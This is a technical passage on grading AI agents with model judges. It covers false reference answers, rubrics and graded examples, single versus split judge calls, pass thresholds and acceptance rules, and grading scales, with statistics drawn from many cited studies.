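The last two columns show that the judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o passed few answers of either kind, as if it required them to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. It would fail almost every agent on a question with an absurd reference. Qwen-2.5-72B mostly graded from its own knowledge and passed three quarters of the true answers. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference.

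To find the cause, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself. When its answer differed from the true reference, they used it as the false reference. The gap in grading accuracy between true and false references almost disappeared, so judges can grade against a false reference when it matches their own answer.

This test is weaker evidence than it seems. On these questions the judge's own answer conflicts with the true reference, so if such conflict alone caused the errors, accuracy should have been lower with the true reference than with the false one. It was nearly equal, perhaps because judges have low confidence in the answers they get wrong. Other results support the explanation more directly. Accuracy fell less on fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. The researchers also read 50 cases in which GPT-4o's verdict became wrong when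 they asked it to reason first, and in all 50 it had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. On SciQ with random swaps, an instruction to use only the reference cut its loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Adding graded examples with swapped references left the loss almost unchanged at 49.2, and asking the judge to reason first increased it to 66.2. But with plausible swaps, reasoning combined with a majority vote over several verdicts reduced the loss from 22.0 to 11.8 points.

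The GPT-5 results don't support Lee and colleagues' claim that the problem is a fundamental limitation of model judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and its accuracy with false references never fell below 95%. The researchers based their claim that bigger models do no better on comparisons within model families, and they tried the alternative prompts only on GPT-4o. Reasoning doesn't fully explain GPT-5's small losses, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost 40 points on SciQ even with reasoning. The experiment does show a serious weakness in many judges of 2024 and 2025, particularly the cheaper ones. But swapping references at random exaggerates the danger, because real errors in references are usually plausible.

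Judges can be too ready to follow a reference when they have no knowledge of the subject. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, studied judges that check the values an agent passes to its tools, such as the identification number of a rental car. In 257 cases, they gave the judge a list of search results with a wrong value visible and the correct value either visible or cut off. Four judges scored a correct value above a wrong one between 92% and nearly 100% of the time when the correct value was visible, but only 40% to 49% of the time when it was cut off, where chance is 50%. No model can know an arbitrary identification number from training, so this fits the finding that judges resist references mainly on facts they know well.

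### Obey, overrule or flag

Researchers disagree about how a judge model should grade when the reference contradicts the model's own knowledge. Lee and colleagues think it should still follow the reference. Some developers write this rule into their prompts. For example, *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of question answering on legal documents, instructs its judge to treat the reference as "the authoritative ground truth".

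There are good reasons to have the judge follow the reference even when the reference seems wrong. A false reference then affects every version of an agent in the same way, and a person can find and correct it. If the judge overrules references, the pass rate depends on what the judge learned in training and may change when the developer replaces the judge. The judge may also wrongly reject a reference that was updated after the judge was trained.

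Following the reference strictly causes grading errors when the reference is incomplete or terse. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean statutes, the judge treated short official answers as absolute and tended to fail answers that were correct but more specific. Its false-fail rate was 10.8%.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of memory in long conversations, includes an example where a model judge was right to overrule the reference. The reference gave the wrong weekday for an event, and two human graders followed it and failed a correct answer. The judge passed the answer and identified the contradiction between the reference and the conversation. This is a single example, and the judge had the conversation to check against. If people grade a calibration set against a bad reference like this one, the developer will record the judge's correct verdict as a false pass.

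Overruling the reference from memory is riskier, because the judge must be able to produce the correct answer itself. If the judge and the agent use the same underlying model, the judge may make the same mistake as the agent and accept the wrong answer.

As a compromise, Feng and colleagues tested FactForm, a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and contains no material error. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm checks it against a short note of facts from Wikipedia, and uses the judge's own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter. The same model finds the evidence and writes the note in separate calls that leave out the agent's answer, so the answer can't influence which evidence it finds.

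That precaution matters because, when Ma and colleagues gave four judges passages chosen for containing the value under review, three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values.

Feng and colleagues tried FactForm on 998 answers from five older systems. Two people fact-checked 400 of them without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong based on the references were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references took an average of 0.161 to 0.198 points off correct answers, while FactForm took off 0.082. FactForm also scored wrong answers higher, at 0.073 on average, compared with 0.027 to 0.071 for the other judges.

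Most of FactForm's gain came from answers the references had wrongly rejected. Among answers they had accepted, a simple pass-or-fail judge was more accurate than FactForm. FactForm can also go wrong when its evidence is loosely worded. For example, it accepted force 9 as the definition of a gale because its note listed gales as forces 8 and 9, while the reference answer was 8. With a different judge model, GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had no clear advantage in average error on the answers all the graders scored. It also costs about four times as much per answer. FactForm is worth using when references are patchy, but it is hard to improve on plain matching if they are complete and current.

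The remaining option is to flag the disagreement for human review. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends this, without assuming that either the label or the judge is right. The reviewers correct the label, clarify the guidelines or improve the judge, depending on what they find.

A judge may fail to flag an answer when it should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges underused the verdict for conflicting evidence, even when they had listed evidence on both sides. Leaving flagged answers out of the pass rate would also bias it. When Feng and colleagues tested several earlier graders, 79 to 89% of the answers that received "cannot judge" were correct.

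The most practical approach is for the judge to grade against the reference and report in a separate field whether the reference looks wrong. Verdicts then stay comparable between versions, and people can correct the reference before the next run.

### Finding bad references

A developer can also find bad references without the judge's flags, for example by running several strong agents and looking for questions on which they all give the same answer and are marked wrong. Wrong answers usually vary more than correct ones, so if the agents agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong references among the 25 multiple-choice questions of one school exam.

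Models make similar mistakes, so their agreement on a different answer doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), all the readable answers agreed on an option other than the reference. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with the 26 to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. A person therefore has to check each suspect question, preferably by looking up the answer before seeing the reference or the agents' answers.

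Such a review can take a lot of work for each correction. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, used a trial run to select 462 questions for expert review, and 112 of them (24%) needed changes. A developer who flagged 8.9% of 400 questions would have to check about 36 and, if 24% of those were faulty, correct about 9.

When results from many models are available, statistics can narrow the search for faulty reference answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Such a method can reveal questions that strong models fail more often than weak models do. Of the questions Land's method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the rest.

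*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistics to choose questions for expert review, and distinguishes wrong references from ambiguous questions and grading faults. A wrong reference needs a new answer, an ambiguous question needs rewriting or a longer list of references, and a grading fault needs a change to the judge or its prompt. For facts that change, the developer can put a date in the question or record when someone last checked the reference.

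All these methods miss a false reference if the agents' answers match it, so the number of errors they find is only a lower bound, as *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out. Checking only failed answers also biases the corrections, since nearly every correction turns a fail into a pass. A developer should therefore also check a random sample of questions, including ones the agents passed. After correcting the references, the developer should regrade the saved answers of every version of the agent. Otherwise the newest version could appear better only because it was graded against corrected references.

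## Rubrics and graded examples

Even when every reference answer is sound, the developer still has to tell the judge what separates one grade from the next. The instruction "score each answer from 0 to 1" sets only the ends of the scale. If the reference is "1931" and the agent answers "the early 1930s", one judge might give 0.8 because the answer is close and another 0.2 because it names no year, and both would be following the instruction. An average of 0.7 over 400 answers could then mean that 70% were right and the rest wrong, or that nearly all were slightly vague.

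A rubric narrows the judge's choice of grade by describing what earns each one. Graded examples narrow it further by showing the judge sample answers with their correct grades.

Judges can still differ widely in how harshly they apply the same criteria. In *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), four judge models and 11 education experts scored teaching material on a five-point scale. For exam questions written by GPT-4o, the experts' average was 2.8, Claude 4 Sonnet's was 3.6 and GPT-4.1's was 4.7. On a tutoring task, Claude ranked GPT-4o first of the four tested models and the experts ranked it third, which doesn't fit the paper's description of such gaps as constant offsets that leave the ranking intact.

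### What written criteria leave open

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) borrows two distinctions from educational testing. A rubric can be holistic, with one overall grade, or analytic, with a grade for each criterion. It can also be general, covering every question, or task-specific, written for only one. A general, holistic rubric is usually enough for a batch of short factual answers. SimpleQA's published grading prompt is a rubric of this kind, with three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) and examples of each.

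A detective game shows why criteria need examples. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, adapted a tabletop game in which players read clues and answer questions about a crime. Their judge, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a model answer and gives a grade from 0 to 3:

- 0 if no element is present and correct, or the answer is misleading or nonsensical
- 1 if some elements are present and correct but most are missing or wrong
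- 2 if most elements are present and correct but some are missing or wrong
- 3 if all elements are present and correct

These criteria are much clearer than "score from 0 to 3", but they don't define "element". In the practice case, players have to say exactly how John Bont died, and the clues point to a strychnine injection. Suppose a player answers "strychnine poisoning". If the elements are poisoning, strychnine and injection, the answer has two of the three and earns a 2. If the elements are the substance and the way it entered his body, the answer has exactly half, which none of the four descriptions covers.

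Someone has to decide how to grade such cases, and a graded example records that decision. Leelawat and Griffin discussed what each of the four levels should mean, then wrote two or three sample answers at each level for every question. They gave the same examples to the five people who checked the judge by grading answers themselves.

### A small rubric at work

Suppose that some of the 400 questions ask for a cause instead of a date. The developer takes a practice question from outside the batch: why did the firm that built a certain bridge go bankrupt? The reference is "It lost money on a fixed-price contract to build a dam." The rubric uses SimpleQA's three grades:

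- **Correct:** the answer gives the cause in the reference, in any wording, and doesn't contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the answer gives a cause that doesn't match the reference.
- **Not attempted:** the answer gives no cause.

The developer then adds three graded examples, each with a reason:

| Sample answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A dam ruined it. The price was fixed at $2 million and the work cost $3 million." | Correct | It identifies the loss on the dam contract. The figures go beyond the reference but don't contradict it. |
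| "It ran out of money in the Depression." | Incorrect | This would be true of almost any firm that failed in 1931, so it doesn't identify the cause. |
| "Newspapers of the time disagree, and I could not establish the cause." | Not attempted | It commits to no cause. |

One question in the batch is about why an airline stopped flying to an island. The reference is "The runway was too short for its new aircraft", and the agent's answer is "The route was no longer commercially viable." A judge with only the written criteria could pass this answer, reasoning that a short runway forced the airline to use small, expensive aircraft and that the agent has therefore given the same cause in other words. The Depression example rules out this reasoning. Lack of commercial viability would explain almost any abandoned route, so the answer is incorrect.

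The reason in the last column makes the example useful for grading answers to other questions. Without it, the example might only lead the judge to reject answers that blame the Depression, which wouldn't help it grade an answer about an airline.

The answer "I could not confirm it, but the runway was probably too short" partly resembles both the correct example and the unattempted one, so these examples don't settle how to grade it. A developer who wants hedged answers to pass when they commit to one cause should add a fourth example of such an answer marked correct.

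### Choosing the examples

The most useful examples are answers that people disagreed about, because the judge would probably grade obvious cases correctly without help. To find them, two people can grade a few dozen answers separately, compare their grades and write down the argument that settled each disagreement. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent grades. If the two graders still disagree after discussing an answer, the question or the rubric probably needs rewriting, and using the answer as an example would only hide the problem.

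Haas and colleagues' repeated grading can also find borderline answers, but people should still decide the grades. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the rubric clauses that judges disagreed about. On one of three datasets, this made the judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

Examples for a general rubric should come from questions outside the test. Otherwise the prompt would contain the reference for a test question and a worked example of how to grade it, making that question easier to grade than the rest. If the same question were also in the calibration set, the judge would look more accurate than it is. Examples for a task-specific rubric have to answer a test question, so the developer should instead keep those answers out of the calibration set. Before measuring agreement, Huynh and colleagues removed the student essays they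 had used as examples.

Every grade needs at least one example, and each should have roughly the same number. If four of five examples are fails, the judge may become biased toward failing answers.

A judge may also rely on surface features that happen to go with a grade in the examples. Of the three examples about the bankrupt firm, only the correct one contains figures, so a judge could learn to pass answers that sound precise. Agents' wrong answers often sound precise too. Adding a wrong answer with figures and a correct one without any would remove this pattern. Length, tone and position in the prompt can mislead a judge in the same way. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of the examples substantially changed models' performance on classification tasks. A simple check is to shuffle the examples and regrade the calibration set. If many verdicts change, the judge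 is relying on the order of the examples as well as their content.

If a judge grades answers on two criteria, the graded examples in its prompt can accidentally teach it that both always get the same grade. This may have happened in *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a judge, GPT-5.4, graded the chatbot's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 on groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer) and on correctness. The judge's prompt had three graded examples, which scored 2, 1 and 0, respectively, on both criteria.

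On correctness, the judge and the human graders gave the same grade to only 18 of the 43 answers. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.144 for correctness and 0.400 for groundedness.

The chatbot's real answers often scored differently on groundedness and correctness. On questions about the deferral rules, every answer was fully grounded, but correctness averaged 1.37. The judge's examples included no answer that was supported by the documents but still partly wrong. Its correctness grades averaged 1.44, compared with 1.24 from human graders, which is consistent with the judge treating grounded answers as correct.

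Farinas and colleagues did not try the judge with different examples or without any, so this explanation is untested. The examples can't be the whole cause, because kappa on correctness rose to 0.463 when the same judge, with the same examples, graded answers from a full-precision copy of the chatbot's model, which answered more accurately. The three people also agreed less on correctness (average pairwise kappa of 0.60) than on groundedness. All these values are imprecise because they come from 43 answers. Still, the result shows that a judge given one example per grade can grade badly.

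### How much examples help

Few experiments compare the same judge with and without graded examples. Liu and colleagues did so on tutoring, the most complex of their four tasks. Adding expert-scored examples reduced the gap between the judge's and the experts' average scores by 20% for Claude and GPT-4.1, but required additional expert time. As in the running example, the judge can still misgrade individual answers when the averages are close.

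Huynh and colleagues tested whether a judge needs many examples. They cut the 10 to 18 examples in the original student essay rubrics to three: one high-scoring, one medium and one low. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank all the essays in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. On a set of argumentative essays, the cut lowered tau from 0.437 to 0.387 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.576 to 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the benefit of a long list may therefore come from its first few examples, although GPT-4o's agreement did fall.

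A second test on the same essays added three examples and some context to rubrics that had none. For GPT-4o, tau rose by between 0.05 and 0.11 on each of five criteria. For Llama, it stayed the same on one criterion and fell slightly on the other four. Examples that help one judge may therefore not help the model that replaces it.

Leelawat and Griffin's comparison of five prompts for their detective game is sometimes relevant here too, although all five relied on graded examples:

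| What the judge received | Same grade as people |
|---|---|
| Criteria, graded examples and the full solution to the case | 86.5% |
| The same material in a different order | 85.2% |
| Criteria and graded examples, without the solution | 85.5% |
| A rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the examples and the solution | 86.8% |
| A rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the examples, without the solution | 87.4% |
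| *Two people compared with each other* | *88.6%* |

Agreement differs by at most 2.2 points between the prompts, and reordering the material alone lowered it by 1.3 points. Leelawat and Griffin chose the prompt with 87.4% agreement for their benchmark, though the typical disagreement was marginally smaller with the plain criteria and examples. The table shows that a judge with good examples can come close to human agreement, but not how much of this is due to the examples. The experimenters wrote the test answers themselves, and an agent's answers may be harder to grade.

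Short examples inside the criteria can also help. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,593 criteria for judging reports from AI research agents. In one experiment, the researchers added brief examples to the criteria, such as the name of a study or policy that would satisfy them. They measured the judge's agreement with experts using macro F1, which scores how well the judge identifies each grade and averages the results. The examples raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points out of 100 with pass-or-fail grades and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three grades.

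When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifications and examples, the judge's agreement with the experts fell by 15 to 22 points. For reports from Google's research agent, it fell from 0.760 to 0.564. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the additions shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the experts graded by the original wording, the judge was applying a different standard, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have agreed with them less.

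In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of instructing a judge. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. When a model rewrote the rubric for HarmBench, a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.436. The same kind of rewriting barely changed GPT-4.1's error on student essays.

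They also tried DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for a better prompt, using graded examples that one model had written and another had checked. With the new prompts, GPT-4o's error on the essays rose from 0.119 to 0.333. On a test of agents that order DNA, four of the five judges had exactly the same error, 0.188, which suggests that the new prompts made them give nearly every trial the same score. DSPy changed both the instructions and the examples, so the examples alone may not explain these results.

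Yet GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric that performed best in the detective game, probably because it worked from human-graded sample answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues' model expanded the criteria without graded answers, and RAND's rewriting model was given the original rubric and some of the questions. A developer who wants a model's help with a rubric should therefore grade some answers first and give them to the model.

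### One call or many

When a rubric has several criteria, the judge can weigh them all in one call, or the developer can make a separate call for each criterion and combine the results in code. With five criteria, separate calls increase the total from 400 calls to 2,000.

Separate calls keep the judge's attention on one criterion and prevent its grade on one from influencing the next. The drawback is that the errors can add up. Suppose an answer passes only if it meets all five criteria, and the judge recognises each one that is met 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers that pass is

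$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

That is well below the sensitivity of 0.90 in the running example, even though each separate verdict is more reliable. Adding up the scores for each criterion is less strict, since a fully correct answer would score 4.75 out of 5 on average. Huynh and colleagues likewise found that strict ways of combining criteria tended to lower agreement with people.

RAND's study is the most detailed evidence for a single call. Dev and colleagues tested five judge models on four tasks for which experts had already scored the responses. On essays and HarmBench, a model split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. On the two biology tasks, the judge checked each required item in its own call, and software added up the results. Averaging their figures over the five judges gives:

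| Task | Error with a single rubric | Error with a split rubric | Judges that did better with a single rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.129 | 0.156 | 5 of 5 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.119 | 0.257 | 5 of 5 |
| Long answers about biology | 0.168 | 0.146 | 2 of 5 |
| Transcripts of agents ordering DNA | 0.058 | 0.092 | 5 of 5 |

The single rubric outperformed split rubrics on three tasks, by a wide margin on HarmBench. RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with weaker grading models, not with split rubrics.

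Anthropic's engineers reached the same conclusion in 2025 while building a research agent. Their rubric, described in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, covered factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. They tried several judges for the different components but found that one call, returning scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgment. They published no figures, but reported that this worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which drug companies had the three largest research budgets.

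In its 2026 guidance on testing agents, Anthropic instead suggests that a separate judge for each dimension can help. The Autorubric framework works this way. Huynh and colleagues found that, for four of the five criteria on the argumentative essays, separate calls agreed with people better than one call that graded all the criteria. This was true for both GPT-4o and Llama, but the gains in tau were small, ranging from 0.004 to 0.049.

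Differences between the tasks explain only part of this dispute, since RAND and Huynh and colleagues both used student essays and their results still point in opposite directions. A more likely explanation is that they compared different things. Huynh and colleagues compared the judge's grade on each criterion, such as organisation, with a human grade on the same criterion. RAND had only one overall human score per essay, so it first had to combine the judge's grades on the sub-criteria into a total. If the weights were wrong, that total could miss the human score even when the judge graded every part well.

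RAND's split rubric for essays also used sub-criteria written by a model and weights that the researchers had tuned on 85 artificial examples. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence against grading human-written criteria in separate calls. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier essay-scoring study in which a model split the rubric, and the average of the parts' scores did better than a single score.

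Whether separate calls help may also depend on the strength of the judge. On the long biology answers, which had up to 22 required items, separate calls cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155. They also helped GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini slightly, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with a single call. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. All five judges were also older models that didn't reason at length before answering, so a current judge may handle a long list in one call more easily.

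None of RAND's four tasks gave the judge a reference answer to match. Short factual questions that have one usually involve only one criterion, whether the answer agrees with the reference, so a single call is the natural choice. If the reference names three firms, the judge can report in the same reply whether each firm is present, and code can apply the rule that all three are required. The judge then doesn't have to decide what counts as "most" of the answer.

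Separate calls make more sense for long reports, where citation accuracy and complete coverage are different questions that people can grade separately. A developer who is unsure can run both prompts on the calibration set and compare the verdicts with the human grades. With 100 labelled answers, a difference of two or three correct verdicts could easily be chance. If the difference is that small, the single call is better because it is cheaper.

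## Score scales and pass thresholds

A rubric describes what earns each grade, but if it has more than two grades, the developer must also decide which ones count as a pass. The pass threshold is the lowest score at which a single answer passes. An acceptance rule sets a cut-off for a whole version of the agent, such as "release the new version only if it passes at least 80% of the questions". The two are easy to confuse because developers may write either one as 0.8, and many tools call both a "threshold".

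A threshold can also apply to the share of valid replies in a single conversation. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's toolkit for building agents, describes a test in which a judge compares each of the agent's replies with a reference and rates it valid or invalid. The threshold in the sample settings is 0.8. A conversation with five replies can therefore pass with one invalid reply, but a conversation with four cannot, because three out of four is only 0.75. If each test case is a single question, the share is always 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.8 has the same effect as one of 0.1.

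### How the threshold affects the comparison

Suppose a judge scores two versions of an agent on the same five questions:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Pass rate with a threshold of 0.7 | 100% | 60% |
| Pass rate with a threshold of 0.8 | 0% | 60% |

Version A leads on the mean score and at a pass threshold of 0.7, but version B leads at 0.8. Which version is better depends on what a score of 0.7 means. If it means a correct answer that lacks a minor detail, A is better. If it means an answer on the right topic that gets the main point wrong, A has answered nothing correctly. Someone has to read the answers that scored 0.7 to find out which it is.

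The choice of threshold can greatly change a model's pass rate. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) used a judge that compares answers with an expert's reference and scores them from 0 to 5. On 170 questions, 82% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored at least 3, but only 52% scored at least 4. This 30-percentage-point difference is larger than the gap of about 23 percentage points between Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at either threshold.

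The judge's prompt explains what the pass threshold means, which is better than giving only a number. A score of 3 or more means the answer is acceptable to show to a student because it covers the core teaching points. But the rubric in the same prompt also allows a score of 3 when one core idea is missing, so the instructions conflict for answers that only just pass.

### Setting the threshold from a calibration set

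Raising the pass threshold reduces false passes and increases false fails. The 8 false passes and 6 false fails in the running example therefore depend on the threshold used.

Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Finance Bench*, provide real data on this. They tested systems that answer questions about companies' climate reports. Human annotators and a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both graded the same 330 answers:

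| | Judge: incorrect | Judge: incomplete | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: incorrect** | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| **People: incomplete** | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| **People: correct** | 18 | 36 | 120 |

Suppose that only the answers people called correct deserve to pass. The developer can pass only the answers that the judge calls correct, or also those that it calls incomplete:

| Judge's grades that count as a pass | False passes | False fails | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate |
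|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 54 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 42% |
| Correct or incomplete | 48 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 62% |

True accuracy is 53%, so the stricter threshold understates the system's accuracy and the looser one overstates it. Mankour and colleagues chose the stricter one because false passes would inflate their benchmark scores.

Whether that is the right choice depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $c_p$ be the cost of a false pass, $c_f$ the cost of a false fail and $p$ the probability that an answer is correct. Passing the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_p$, and failing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_f$. Passing is therefore cheaper when

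$$p > \frac{c_p}{c_p + c_f}$$

A judge's score is rarely a reliable estimate of $p$, but we can use the calibration set to estimate $p$ for each grade. People rated the answer correct in 87% of the cases where the judge called it correct (120 of 138), 55% where the judge called it incomplete (36 of 66) and 14% where the judge called it incorrect (18 of 126). If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the pass threshold is 50%, and incomplete answers should pass. If a false pass is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%, and they should fail. The decision changes when a false pass is 1.2 times as bad. With only 66 incomplete answers, the 55% could easily be off by ten points, so the calibration set is too small to show whether they should pass when the two errors are about equally bad.

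These percentages also depend on the agent. If a new version is right more often, more of the answers that the judge labels incomplete will probably be correct, and the cheapest threshold may be lower. The developer should still apply one threshold to all versions in a comparison. If the developer uses the verdicts only to compare versions, the threshold with the highest Youden's J is a reasonable choice. Here J is nearly the same for both thresholds, at 0.57 for the stricter and 0.59 for the looser.

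A threshold that works best on one set of labelled answers may do so partly by luck. Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide to an open-source testing tool, recommends never tuning on some of the labelled examples. It also suggests refining the rubric until the judge agrees with people on more than 90% of examples. But even a useless judge can have high raw agreement, so sensitivity and specificity are better targets.

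### Default thresholds in evaluation tools

Evaluation tools often apply a default threshold when developers don't set one. DeepEval's *G-Eval*, a judge for custom criteria, returns a score from 0 to 1 and by default passes scores of 0.5 or higher. Microsoft's Copilot Studio tests whether an answer has the same meaning as the expected one, with a default passing score of 50. Google Cloud's *EvaluationMetricsThresholds* lists a scale of 0 to 4 for similarity in meaning, with a pass at 3, and requires a perfect 1.0 for the correctness of tool calls.

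DeepEval and Google Cloud give no reason for these numbers, and Microsoft explains only that the threshold separates pass from fail. The best argument for 0.5 is that, under the rule above for weighing errors, it would be the right threshold if the score were the probability that the answer is correct and both kinds of error were equally serious. Neither condition is generally true. A default of 1.0 at least clearly means that every expected tool call must be right.

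DeepEval's default threshold can conflict with the rubric. Its documentation includes a sample rubric with four bands on a 0 to 10 scale: factually incorrect (0 to 2), mostly correct (3 to 6), correct but missing minor details (7 to 9) and fully correct (10). Under the default threshold, an answer that scores 4 fails and one that scores 5 passes, although both are in the "mostly correct" band. DeepEval also has a strict mode, which passes only perfect answers and would fail one that lacks a minor detail.

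Other tools have no default threshold. Promptfoo's judge returns a score and a separate pass-or-fail verdict. Unless the developer sets a threshold, only the verdict counts, so an answer graded on a rubric that asks for graded scores can score 0.2 and still pass. If the developer sets a threshold, the answer must reach it and also receive a "pass" from the judge.

Splunk's *Ground Truth Adherence* returns true if the response is equivalent to the reference and false otherwise. For a judge like this, the wording of the prompt sets the standard for passing, as it does in the BrowseComp variants that treat ambiguous answers differently.

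### Acceptance rules for a whole version

Suppose that a version would pass exactly 80% of questions in the long run, and the developer accepts any version that passes at least 80 out of 100. The number of passes, $X$, varies by chance around 80, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$. The probability that the version fails the rule is

$$P(X \le 79) = \sum_{k=0}^{79} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{100-k} \approx 0.44$$

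If the rule requires more than 80 passes, the probability of rejection is 0.54. Either way, about half the time the developer rejects a version that meets the standard.

More questions barely help this version, because its results remain centred on the cut-off. They do help to identify versions that are clearly better or worse:

| Long-run pass rate | Chance of acceptance with 100 questions | Chance of acceptance with 400 questions |
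|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 1% |
| 80% | 56% | 53% |
| 85% | 93% | Over 99% |

These figures assume a new random sample of questions each time. If the developer reuses the same questions, results vary less between runs, because the agent always passes some and always fails others. A version whose average is at the cut-off will still miss it in roughly half its runs.

A developer who wants to be fairly sure that an accepted version has a long-run pass rate above 80% has to require more passes. If the rule requires 87 passes out of 100, a version with a rate of 80% has only a 5% chance of acceptance. But the rule would also reject a version at 85% about two times in three, and one at 90% about one time in eight. This is the same trade-off as with the pass threshold, except that the errors now concern whole versions. The developer should therefore decide whether it is worse to release a version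 that is too weak or to hold back a good one.

### Comparing scales

Adding grades to a scale usually lowers the measured agreement between judges and people. Sharma and colleagues graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, then merged the last two grades to make a second scale with two grades. Macro F1 between judges and experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They concluded that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making it easier to tell good reports from bad ones.

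Part of this drop is arithmetic. If all grades were equally common, random guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. The lower figure for three grades therefore isn't by itself evidence that the judges graded less carefully.

The 330 answers from Mankour and colleagues illustrate the problem. Each row below uses the same grades from the same judge:

| How the grades are compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
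|---|---|---|
| Three grades | 69% | 0.51 |
| Two grades, with "incomplete" counted as incorrect | 78% | 0.57 |
| Two grades, with "incomplete" counted as correct | 84% | 0.64 |

Even kappa rises when the middle grade is removed, because 81 of the 103 disagreements involved an answer that people or the judge had called incomplete. Merging grades can also hide a weak judge. With all three grades, the small model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people on only 179 answers, while Claude agreed with them on 227. Counting "incomplete" as correct raised those totals to 280 for Llama and 277 for Claude.

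Another common measure is the share of scores within one point of the expert's. Van Mullem and colleagues compared their judge's scores with an expert's on 100 answers. Averaged over three runs, the judge matched the expert's score exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. They had refined the judge's prompt on the same 100 answers, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

"Within one point" is also a looser standard on a shorter scale. Two graders picking whole numbers at random would be within one point of each other 26% of the time on a scale of 0 to 10, 44% on a scale of 0 to 5 and 78% on a scale of 0 to 2.

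A one-point error changes whether an answer passes only if it moves the score across the threshold. With a threshold of 3, an answer that deserves 5 but gets 4 still passes, while one that deserves 3 but gets 2 wrongly fails. The effect on the pass rate depends on how many answers are next to the threshold. In the programming test, 30% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored exactly 3. A judge that was one point stricter would stay within one point of the original score on every answer, yet it would cut the pass rate from 82% to 52%.

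*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested how the grading scale affects agreement between human and model scores. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The average human and model scores for each item were compared using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. The correlation was 0.853 on the scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

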